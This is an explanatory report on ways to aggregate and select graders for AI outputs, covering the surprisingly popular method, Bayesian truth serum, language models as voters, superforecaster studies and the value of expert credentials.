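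If people start out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely, someone who says yes should put the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent, and so expect 78 per cent of people to say yes. Someone who says no should put the chance at 20 per cent and expect 66 per cent to say yes. Since 60 per cent of people actually say yes and 40 per cent say no, the average prediction is 73.2 per cent for "yes" and 26.8 per cent for "no". The share of people who say no is therefore about 13 points higher than predicted.

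The general argument is short. Let $v$ be the share of people who choose the correct answer, and $v'$ the share who would have chosen it if it had been wrong. As long as people's votes carry some information about the truth, $v$ is larger than $v'$. Someone who gives the correct answer a probability of $q$ will predict that it gets a share of

$$qv+(1-q)v',$$

which is less than $v$ unless that person is certain. The average prediction for the correct answer is therefore too low, and the correct answer beats it.

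### Why votes and confidence are not enough

A more familiar remedy for a mistaken majority is to give more weight to people who are more confident. This didn't help with the Philadelphia question, because people on both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also show that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They construct two questions that produce the same votes and confidence but have opposite answers.

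| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| "Yes" votes predicted by those who say yes | 85.7% | 50.0% |
| "Yes" votes predicted by those who say no | 71.4% | 25.0% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81.0% | 41.7% |
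| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

The first three rows are the same for both questions, so any rule that uses only those figures must give both the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. The questions differ in what people knew beforehand. In the Philadelphia case, "yes" already seemed slightly more likely, and 95 per cent of people would have said yes if that had been the right answer. In the Columbia case, "yes" seemed unlikely, and only 17 per cent would have said yes if the right answer had been no. This background affects people's predictions, but it can't be inferred from their votes and confidence.

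Confidence can still be useful when better-informed people are also more confident. In the experiments where Prelec and colleagues recorded confidence, the surprisingly popular answer made 35.8 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2 per cent fewer than a confidence-weighted vote, so the confidence-weighted vote made about 15 per cent fewer errors than the majority vote.

### Tests on people

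Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, and it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The improvement varied greatly between subjects.

The reduction in errors was largest for state capitals, where choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 48 per cent fewer errors. Three groups of 32 to 51 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Princeton, judged 50 statements that named the largest city in a state as its capital. These statements suit the method unusually well because they can all lead people into the same mistake, and those who know the right answer can easily see why others would get it wrong.

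When 39 online workers answered 80 general-knowledge questions, the method made only 14 per cent fewer errors. For 81 per cent of these questions, people's average prediction of the vote was close to an even split, between 40 and 60 per cent. When people have little idea how others will vote, the surprisingly popular answer is usually the majority's answer. The researchers had also chosen the questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. The majority may be wrong far less often on a typical batch of AI outputs, so the method would have fewer wrong verdicts to correct and more right ones that it could overturn.

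Twenty-five dermatologists, with an average of 10.5 years of experience, also took part. They judged photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and predicted how other dermatologists' answers would split. Biopsies supplied the correct answers for all 80 lesions. The surprisingly popular answer agreed with the correct answers more closely (measured by kappa) than the majority answer or the confidence-based methods did, as it did in every other study. Each lesion had at most 25 votes, so the method can be useful without hundreds of people.

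In the last experiments, 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and sensibly guessed low when unsure. A majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter, so the result is strongly biased towards low prices.

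The surprisingly popular method removed this bias by lowering the share of people who had to call a work expensive from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent. This is similar to the quorum rule that improved groups of radiologists, but the radiologists' threshold came from mammograms with known results, while this one came from people's predictions. An evaluator whose graders pass nearly everything could likewise use predictions when there are no reference answers for setting a quorum. The predictions don't create expertise, though, and in both groups the method distinguished cheap works from expensive ones about as well as the group's best individuals did.

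Small studies can easily miss the method's advantage. Prelec and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 30 ideal respondents and 50 questions. The surprisingly popular answer did significantly better than the majority answer in only 392 of them, and the majority answer did significantly better in none. Real people don't reason ideally, so the majority answer could still do better in practice.

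### A plausible but wrong AI answer

Suppose the twelve graders judge the lamotrigine schedule and predict how many of the panel will pass it. The nine who pass it see a standard schedule and expect 90 per cent to agree. The three who flag it know about the interaction with valproate and that many people forget it, so they expect 70 per cent to pass the schedule. The average prediction is 85 per cent, but only 75 per cent pass it, so "unsafe" is the surprisingly popular verdict.

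The result depends on what the informed graders believe about their colleagues, as the invented cases below show.

| | Actual passes | Passes predicted by the nine who pass it | Passes predicted by the three who flag it | Average prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answer, and the three expect others to miss the fault | 75% | 90% | 70% | 85% | Unsafe (correct) |
| Faulty answer, but the three think the fault is obvious | 75% | 90% | 20% | 72.5% | Safe (wrong) |
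| Sound answer, but the three misremember a drug interaction | 75% | 90% | 70% | 85% | Unsafe (wrong) |

In the second case, three graders know the truth but assume everyone else does too. Experts who rarely work with beginners could easily make this mistake. The method will fail here unless these three graders expect more than 30 per cent of the panel to pass the answer.

In the third case, the method overturns a correct majority. Someone who believes in an obscure danger that doesn't exist may also expect to be outnumbered, which produces the same numbers as in the first case. The theory rules this out by assuming that people know how others would vote under each answer. If the nine had known that a quarter of graders flag even sound answers, they wouldn't have predicted that 90 per cent would pass this one.

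Like a majority vote, the method can't find a fault that nobody on the panel recognises. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer best supported by the available evidence may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading.

With twelve graders, each vote changes the result by about 8 percentage points, so the 10-point gap in the first case is little more than one vote. Sending such an answer to a specialist would be more sensible than failing it automatically. A trial on answers with known faults would show how often the surprisingly popular verdict is right when it disagrees with the majority.

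Some graders may find it hard to predict other people's verdicts. Prelec and colleagues expect these graders to guess at random or predict an even split, which would bring the result closer to the majority's answer. If the three informed graders in the first case had all predicted an even split, the average prediction would have been 80 per cent and the verdict would still have been correct.

### Paying for honest predictions

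A grader who wants an answer to win can vote for it and then predict that few others will, making its support look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the *Bayesian truth serum*, a payment rule that Prelec introduced in 2004. It rewards people for accurate predictions and also gives each person a score for their answer,

$$\log\frac{\text{actual share of votes for the answer}}{\text{predicted share of votes for the answer}}.$$

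This score is positive if the answer was more popular than people predicted. With the simple averages from the first lamotrigine case, graders who flagged the schedule would score $\ln(25/15)$, or 0.51, and those who passed it would score $\ln(75/85)$, or −0.13. In theory, people who expect others to answer honestly do best by being honest themselves. The evaluator can therefore pay for honest reports without knowing which verdict is right, which is useful for questions nobody can check. But the rule doesn't give graders knowledge they lack, so a grader who believes in a drug interaction that doesn't exist would honestly report it.

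### More answers and longer outputs

With more than two possible answers, several can beat their predictions at once. Prelec and colleagues therefore use a more detailed comparison. For each answer $k$, they calculate

$$V(k)=f_k\sum_i\frac{m_{k\to i}}{m_{i\to k}},$$

where $f_k$ is the share of people who chose $k$ and $m_{k\to i}$ is the share of votes for answer $i$ that those people predict on average. The answer with the highest value wins. An answer does well if its supporters expect many people to choose the alternatives, while supporters of the alternatives expect few to choose it. In the Philadelphia example from the table, "yes" scores 0.8 and "no" scores 2. For more than two answers, the proof assumes that people who vote for an answer think it more likely than anyone else does.

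In *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, McCoy (2018) asked people to predict the most common answers others would give to questions without a fixed list of answers. A similar method could help when graders must say what type of error an AI answer contains. For example, graders could name the most serious fault they see in an AI-written report and the faults they expect others to name.

Rankings are harder, because five replies can be put in 120 orders and nobody can give a sensible prediction for each. Researchers have found that it is enough to ask which reply or ranking others will favour most. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) finds that this approach needs a larger share of experts the worse the other voters are.

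For example, suppose people are ranking four replies. Guessing would give the exact order 4 per cent of the time, and experts get it right 54 per cent of the time. If everyone else gets it right 15 per cent of the time, the condition that Hosseini and colleagues use guarantees success, given enough voters, when about 10 per cent are experts. If everyone else gets it right only 8 per cent of the time, the guarantee requires about 22 per cent. When they fitted their models to real votes, they found a large group between the experts and the non-experts, so moderately qualified voters may make up much of a typical crowd. On the real data, the method did significantly better than a standard voting rule that compares the options in pairs.

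### Language models as the voters

The participants in these experiments did not grade AI outputs. Recent studies have used language models as the voters instead of people, and the original rule has generally done no better than a majority vote.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) had five open models each answer every question 25 times and predict how the votes would divide. The questions covered common sense, general facts, future events and expert knowledge. Neither the surprisingly popular rule nor any other way of combining the 125 votes consistently improved accuracy. Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 per cent of the time on a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, but was no better than guessing on the other sets.

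Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that the method needs a minority that knows the right answer and predicts the majority's error, and that groups of language models seldom contain one. The models could predict one another's answers better than they could identify the truth. The theory also requires votes to be independent once the right answer is known, so voters can't share any other reason to agree. But some pairs of models tended to agree even when they had to choose A, B, C or D in response to a string of random characters, which had no right answer.

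Models' confidence didn't solve the problem either. On the harder questions, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that confident answers were often wrong, and that a model's stated confidence predicted its correctness about as well as it predicted other models' agreement.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason why choosing the surprisingly popular answer can do worse than a majority vote. They used past answers to calculate how likely each model was to choose an option given another model's choice, rather than asking the models for predictions. In a simulation with four models that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time on two-option questions, the majority was right 85.1 per cent of the time and the surprisingly popular answer 79.9 per cent.

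In one of their examples, two models are always right and two guess at random. On some questions, both reliable models choose A and both guessers choose B. The reliable models always agree, so each one's vote for A predicts the other's. Based on past answers, the expected count is therefore 2.33 votes for A and 1.67 for B. Each option gets two votes, which is more than expected for B, so B is surprisingly popular and the rule wrongly picks it. The rule can discount accurate graders' votes because those graders tend to agree with one another.

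Ai and colleagues reverse this effect by calculating each answer's expected votes if the other models had chosen differently. In the example, this reduces the expected votes for A to 1.67, and A wins. The reversed rule was right 90.5 per cent of the time in the simulation. On real data, the gains over a majority vote were smaller. When four models chose the better of two AI replies, accuracy rose from 72.2 to 73.3 per cent, and on multiple-choice exam questions it rose from 89.3 to 90.0 per cent.

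The reversed rule gave little protection against a shared mistake. On exam questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, a majority vote was right 17.2 per cent of the time and the reversed rule 18.7 per cent. Another method from the same paper, which estimated each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and weighted the votes accordingly, was right only 24.8 per cent of the time.

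Two other tests used tasks closer to professional grading. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, and the surprisingly popular rule was also less accurate. But the truth-serum scores were better estimates of how likely each verdict was to be right, with 21 to 32 per cent less error, so they might help an evaluator decide which verdicts to recheck.

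In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), three models marked 761 student assignments from three British universities. At all three universities, a loose variant of the surprisingly popular rule agreed less closely with the human marks than a simple average did. The variant chose the mark to which the models gave the highest average probability, so it didn't use predictions about other markers. All three models also gave weak work too much credit and strong work too little, and a rule that only combines their marks is unlikely to correct that.

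These results are a weak guide to how the method would work with people. A nurse who knows about valproate may remember not knowing, or may have seen colleagues make the mistake, so her prediction can contain information that her verdict doesn't. Using the models' past answers left out any such insight, and when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models directly for predictions, the predictions seldom helped.

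### Checking the minority's reasons

An evaluator could also ask graders to explain their verdicts. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*. They collected many answers to each question, along with the reasoning behind them, and had a model rank the reasoning without seeing the final answers. A majority vote was 63.8 per cent accurate, and combining the vote counts with this ranking raised accuracy to about 70.9 per cent. Most of the gain came from questions where a popular wrong answer had outnumbered the correct one.

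Letting the models discuss their answers was much less effective. Ji and colleagues looked at medical questions where the most common first answer was wrong but at least one model had the right one. After a discussion in which the models could see who had said what, the group still chose that wrong answer 73 per cent of the time.

The evaluator could ask anyone who flags the lamotrigine schedule to name the fault, then have a pharmacist check the claim. This would separate graders who know about valproate from graders who have invented an interaction, which votes and predictions may not do. It would also cost less than having the pharmacist grade every answer. But the checker must be able to recognise a good reason. When very few of the answers to a question were correct, the model that Ji and colleagues used to rank reasoning placed wrong answers above correct ones more often than not.

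## Do small teams of top forecasters beat large crowds?

When most of a panel makes the same mistake, combining their verdicts in a better way seldom improves accuracy much, so an evaluator may do better to choose more accurate graders. Some of the largest experiments on that choice come from forecasting, where researchers have compared small groups of people with excellent records against crowds of several hundred.

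Forecasting is an unusually clean test because nobody knows the answers when forecasters make their predictions, but everyone can see them later. The crowds that judged news stories could at best match the fact-checkers' opinions, but a prediction that a prime minister will resign is right or wrong regardless of what experts think.

### The Brier score

Forecasters usually give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The Brier score measures how far those probabilities were from what happened:

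$$B=\sum_j (f_j-o_j)^2,$$

where $f_j$ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome $j$, and $o_j$ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 2.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone who says an event is 90 per cent likely. If it happens, the score is $(0.9-1)^2+(0.1-0)^2$, or 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is 1.62. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5 every time.

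Forecasters can't improve their expected score, where lower is better, by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.42 if she says so, 0.50 if she says 90 per cent and 0.60 if she claims to be certain. An evaluator could score graders in the same way by asking each one how likely an AI answer is to be faulty.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which five university-led teams forecast world events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 people made over a million predictions. After the second year, IARPA stopped funding every team except the Good Judgment Project, which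 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led (Luckbox, *The Superforecasters*).

Most of the project's forecasters resembled moderately qualified graders. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training, but they didn't have to specialise in the subjects of the questions.

In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,200 people to twelve conditions. Some people worked alone, some worked in teams, and others traded in a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as a forecast. Some also received about 45 minutes of training in skills such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers called the five best performers from each condition, roughly the top 2 per cent, *superforecasters*. In the second year, these 60 people worked in five teams of twelve.

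The superforecasters were much more accurate than anyone else. The table gives average Brier scores for individual forecasters in the second year, on questions open for at least a month.

| Group | Forecasts in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
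| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as people working alone were in the last week. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so some groups may have answered easier ones. But the superforecasters still led by a wide margin when the researchers standardised the scores within each question.

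In the middle two weeks, untrained people working alone scored 0.20 worse than superforecasters. Training and ordinary teamwork together account for 0.11 of that gap, with teamwork contributing more. Trained people in ordinary teams still scored 0.09 worse than superforecasters. In the first week, they scored 0.15 worse, out of a total gap of 0.21.

Selection probably doesn't explain all of the last step, because superforecasters also had more capable teammates and worked much harder. They averaged 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Separating these causes would have required leaving some of the best performers in ordinary teams.

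Mellers and colleagues expected that the superforecasters would fall back towards the average in the second year if their first-year results had been mostly luck. The superforecasters did not fall back that year or the next. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) conclude that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created.

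That conclusion fits the results for ordinary forecasters who gave probabilities. Their rankings in consecutive seasons had a correlation of only 0.38, so some of the people at the top must have been lucky, and one would expect their scores to drop. Working in an elite team may have improved their forecasts enough to hide that drop.

The benefit of teamwork that Mellers and colleagues found is compatible with the Zurich experiment. They measured the accuracy of individuals, and the individual students in Zurich also became more accurate when they saw one another's estimates, even though their pooled estimate barely improved. It also seems to matter that the forecasters could exchange news articles and reasons as well as numbers. In the first year, untrained people who saw only the spread of other people's forecasts scored 0.39 in the middle two weeks, barely better than the 0.40 of those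 who saw nothing. Untrained people in teams scored 0.33.

### Elite groups against pooled crowds

An evaluator who hired ordinary forecasters would pool their answers, so an elite group has to beat the pool, not just its average member. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compares the accuracy of pooled forecasts from four groups on the same 136 questions, using data from the tournament's fourth season. The groups were 139 superforecasters working in teams, 122 superforecasters trading in a prediction market, 430 ordinary forecasters working in teams, and 404 ordinary forecasters trading in a separate market.

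In the markets, people traded contracts that paid 100 dollars of play money if an event happened and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 30 dollars implied a probability of about 30 per cent. In the teams, each person gave a probability, and the researchers combined everyone's forecasts in two ways.

The simple method was to average each person's latest forecast. The full method used only the more recent forecasts and gave more weight to people with good records, so that the most accurate person in the ordinary crowd counted about 16 times as much as the middle one. It then moved the average $\bar p$ away from 50 per cent:

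$$\hat p=\frac{\bar p^{\,a}}{\bar p^{\,a}+(1-\bar p)^a}.$$

The researchers set $a$ to 1.5 for the ordinary teams, which turns an average of 70 per cent into 78. This sharpening can help because people often have different evidence for the same outcome. Each forecaster is cautious because they have only part of it, and averaging their forecasts preserves that caution even though the combined evidence is stronger.

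The elite group's lead depended on which methods the researchers compared.

| Elite group | Ordinary crowd | Elite Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Elite score lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 139 in teams, simple average | 430 in teams, simple average | 0.166 | 0.228 | 27% |
| 139 in teams, full method | 430 in teams, full method | 0.156 | 0.203 | 23% |
| 122 in a market | 404 in a market | 0.173 | 0.215 | 20% |
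| 139 in teams, simple average | 430 in teams, full method | 0.166 | 0.203 | 18% |
| 24 to 28 in two teams, simple average | 430 in teams, full method | 0.176 | 0.203 | 13% |

(Atanasov and colleagues give 15 per cent for the fourth comparison, but their own scores imply 18.)

Giving the ordinary crowd the better method reduced the elite group's lead but didn't eliminate it. The researchers drew ten pairs of elite teams, and every pair, using a simple average, beat the whole ordinary crowd using the full method. The lead looks smaller when the scores are converted to probabilities than when it is given as a percentage. On a yes-or-no question, giving the correct outcome a probability of 68 per cent earns a score of 0.203, and giving it 72 per cent earns 0.156.

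A much smaller ordinary crowd might have done almost as well as the 430, because a crowd gains little from its last few hundred members when people share errors. Atanasov and colleagues didn't report how accuracy changed with the size of the ordinary crowd, so these results don't show that each superforecaster was worth 16 ordinary forecasters.

The market results are the best evidence that selection helps even without elite teamwork. The 122 elite traders worked independently, and 82 of them had come straight from ordinary markets, yet their Brier score was 20 per cent lower than the ordinary traders' score. Some of their advantage may have come from practice, since 62 per cent of all the ordinary forecasters were new that season. The ordinary crowds had also lost their best members to the elite groups, so the study compared the top 2 per cent with everyone else rather than with a full crowd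 that included them.

The choice of forecasters affected accuracy much more than whether they worked in teams or markets. The small difference between teams and markets could be due to chance. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, an earlier study of more than 2,400 ordinary forecasters, shows that the method of pooling can easily change such a comparison. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of people's forecasts, but team forecasts beat the market when combined using a weighted and sharpened average.

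Atanasov and colleagues also looked at why the elite groups did better. Both kinds of group were well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. The elite groups were better at discrimination, giving high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't. Moving a crowd's average forecast closer to 0 or 100 per cent can correct excessive caution, but the crowd needs better information or better judgment to distinguish between two events with the same average forecast.

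### How small should a selected group be?

In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014) could vary the size of a selected group much more widely, because they had data from an online game with about 2.5 million players. The players, called managers, pick teams of English Premier League footballers and earn points when those footballers play well. Each week a manager names one footballer as captain, whose points count double. The researchers treated each choice of captain as a vote for the best footballer of the week.

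They ranked 61,635 managers using only the number of seasons each had played and their past results. Then, for each of the 38 weeks of the 2012/13 season, they took the captain chosen most often by the top-ranked manager, the top two, the top three and so on. The ranking was crude, since the model behind it explained only about a fifth of the differences between managers' scores. But it used no data from the season it was predicting, so a manager could have followed the same strategy at the time.

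| Whose choice of captain | Points over the season |
|---|---|
| One manager, picked at random | 212 on average |
| One of the top 100, picked at random | 277 on average |
| All 61,635 managers, by vote | about 280 |
| Any top-ranked group of up to 10,000, by vote | more than 300 |

Most members of the best groups did much worse individually than their group did. Of the 10,000 top-ranked managers, 93 per cent chose captains who scored no more than 300 points. Giving better managers' votes more weight improved the result only slightly. Thirty managers picked at random did about as well as all 61,635.

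A selected group of 10,000 is not a small panel, and the results of the smallest groups varied considerably as each new manager joined. This study therefore supports excluding weak judges more than it supports relying on three or four strong ones.

Goldstein and colleagues explain the decline in large crowds with a simple model. The best manager chooses the better of two players 80 per cent of the time, and each manager further down the ranking is a little closer to a coin toss:

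$$p_m=\tfrac12+0.3\times0.98^{\,m-1}.$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability that the manager ranked $m$ is right. If the managers err independently, a majority vote is most accurate with the top 61, when it is right more than 99 per cent of the time. With 10,000 managers, it is right only about 62 per cent of the time. Every manager in the model does better than chance, but thousands of nearly random votes outweigh the good ones. In the lamotrigine example, an evaluator would have to know how quickly accuracy falls from the best nurse to the worst before deciding whether to hire all twelve.

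### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters are chosen for their forecasting record rather than their knowledge of a field, so they can also help test whether a good record can replace specialist knowledge. The Penn Today article *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that superforecasters' combined forecasts were about 30 per cent better than those of the US intelligence community. Atanasov and colleagues cite a working paper on this comparison, which used forecasts from intelligence analysts' own prediction market. The two sets of forecasts may therefore have been combined differently, as well as made by different people.

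The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a more direct comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran it in 2022 to collect predictions about threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write reasons that would improve other people's forecasts.

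The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025. In its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

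This overall tie hides differences between subjects. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the progress that AI systems actually made.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
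| The actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters were closer than the experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Even within this tournament, neither forecasters with strong records nor specialists were more accurate on every question.

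Both groups erred in the same direction on both subjects. If we treat the Olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 1.91 and the experts' is 1.67, both close to the worst possible score of 2. No average of the two forecasts would have been good. The four AI results are also closely related, since anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would probably have missed all of them. They are therefore weak evidence that specialists usually know better.

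The median forecast of all participants was still about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals did not beat a formula that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend, and the median did not beat the trend formula either. An evaluator should therefore check whether a simple automatic test would do as well before paying for either kind of panel.

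The institute now surveys a continuing panel of experts on AI progress. It also runs ForecastBench, which Longterm Wiki describes as comparing language models with superforecasters and the general public on questions whose answers the models can't have seen. A model that did well would have a scored forecasting record, which human graders usually lack.

### Choosing graders without a record

The forecasting results suggest that an evaluator should prefer a few graders with proven accuracy to a much larger unproven panel. The Good Judgment Project chose its first superforecasters after scoring them on 85 questions. Most people who grade AI outputs have no comparable record, so evaluators usually choose them by qualification or job title. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, however, found that education, experience and eminence had little to do with accuracy.

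Finding top forecasters by their track records costs money. In the first year, the project paid $150 to each forecaster who met the minimum requirements. If everyone who started had earned it, the payments would have come to about $5,600 for each of the 60 superforecasters, though that money also covered a year of forecasts from everybody else. Such a search makes no sense for an evaluator with $600 to spend on one answer, but it could be worthwhile for a developer who will need the same kind of judgment thousands of times.

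Graders might need fewer test items than forecasters, because chance plays a smaller part in whether they are right. In late 2011, forecasters were asked whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters put the chance at about 20 per cent and later lowered it. Then a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. The killing counted, and trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The lamotrigine schedule, by contrast, is already unsafe when the grader reads it, so later events can't make a careful verdict wrong.

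But graders often have less opportunity than forecasters to make up for missing knowledge. Forecasting questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the best forecasters kept returning to them as news came in. A grader who spends ten minutes on the dosing schedule and doesn't know that valproate affects lamotrigine may see no reason to look anything up.

A person's track record may also be a poor guide to how well they make a different kind of judgment. In the Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks to humanity. An evaluator who tests graders on short factual answers should therefore be cautious about trusting the top scorers to judge a long research report whose conclusions nobody can yet check.

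## Do credentials and experience show who is accurate?

Without scored records, an evaluator has to choose graders by signs such as qualifications, experience and reputation. Suppose a neurologist applies to grade answers about epilepsy drugs. She holds a specialist certificate, has practised for twenty years and has the respect of her colleagues. None of this measures her accuracy. The evaluator would need a scored result for that, such as her catching 45 of 50 planted dosing errors.

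Researchers define "expert" differently. The psychologist James Shanteau relied on reputation, counting people as experts if their own profession recognised them as highly skilled. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, hold that expertise leads to superior, reproducible performance, which has to be measured.

### When experience produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what the person is judging. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions despite expecting to disagree on many issues. Klein had studied how fire commanders make good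 decisions under pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong.

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A share trader has much less to learn from, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it.

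Chess meets both conditions, and players differ greatly in skill. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that it takes 10,000 hours to become a master and that masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. Mediocre players often don't even consider the best move. Under the standard Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91 per cent of the available points. Weather forecasters also learn quickly whether they were right, but they predict temperature and rain better than hail.

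Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he was usually right. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he was infecting them himself. Paying graders for matching the majority could have a similar effect, since a grader who correctly flags a fault that everyone else missed would lose money and learn to stop flagging such faults.

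Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that competence depends on the task as well as the person. He sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed.

| Performed well | Performed poorly | Did both, depending on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

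The professions that did well mostly judge things that stay still and behave predictably, while the others mostly judge what people will do. The two groups also differ in the feedback they get. Collins, in *Expertise*, points out that recruiters and admissions officers typically don't see how their choices perform. They also can't see how the people they rejected would have done.

When cues are weak, even a simple formula can match or beat an experienced professional. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with professionals. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, professionals were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 found no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on different days.

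Auditors appear on both sides of Shanteau's list because they may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule in most professions. A job title may therefore be too broad to show whether someone can judge a particular kind of AI output.

Their conditions apply to intuition, so a grader who looks everything up could be accurate without meeting them. But graders learn through experience to notice when a case is unusual and so worth looking up.

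### Political experts

Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts is the best-known case of credentials failing to predict accuracy. According to Kahneman and Klein, highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting. They conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to predict.

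The superforecasters' success is consistent with this, since their questions stayed open for only a few months on average. But it does show that some people can forecast shorter political questions well, even if degrees and job titles are a poor way to find them. An evaluator who learns that experts did no better than laypeople should therefore check whether anyone did well before deciding that the task is hopeless.

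### Doctors' years in practice

Medicine has the most evidence on experience. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. Most found that the more experienced doctors did worse. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers the following sixteen years and reports very different results.

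| Performance of more experienced doctors | Evaluations published by June 2004 | Evaluations published from June 2004 to November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Worse on some or all measures | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |
| Rose with experience, then fell | 2 (3%) | not listed |
| No association | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Better on some or all measures | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |

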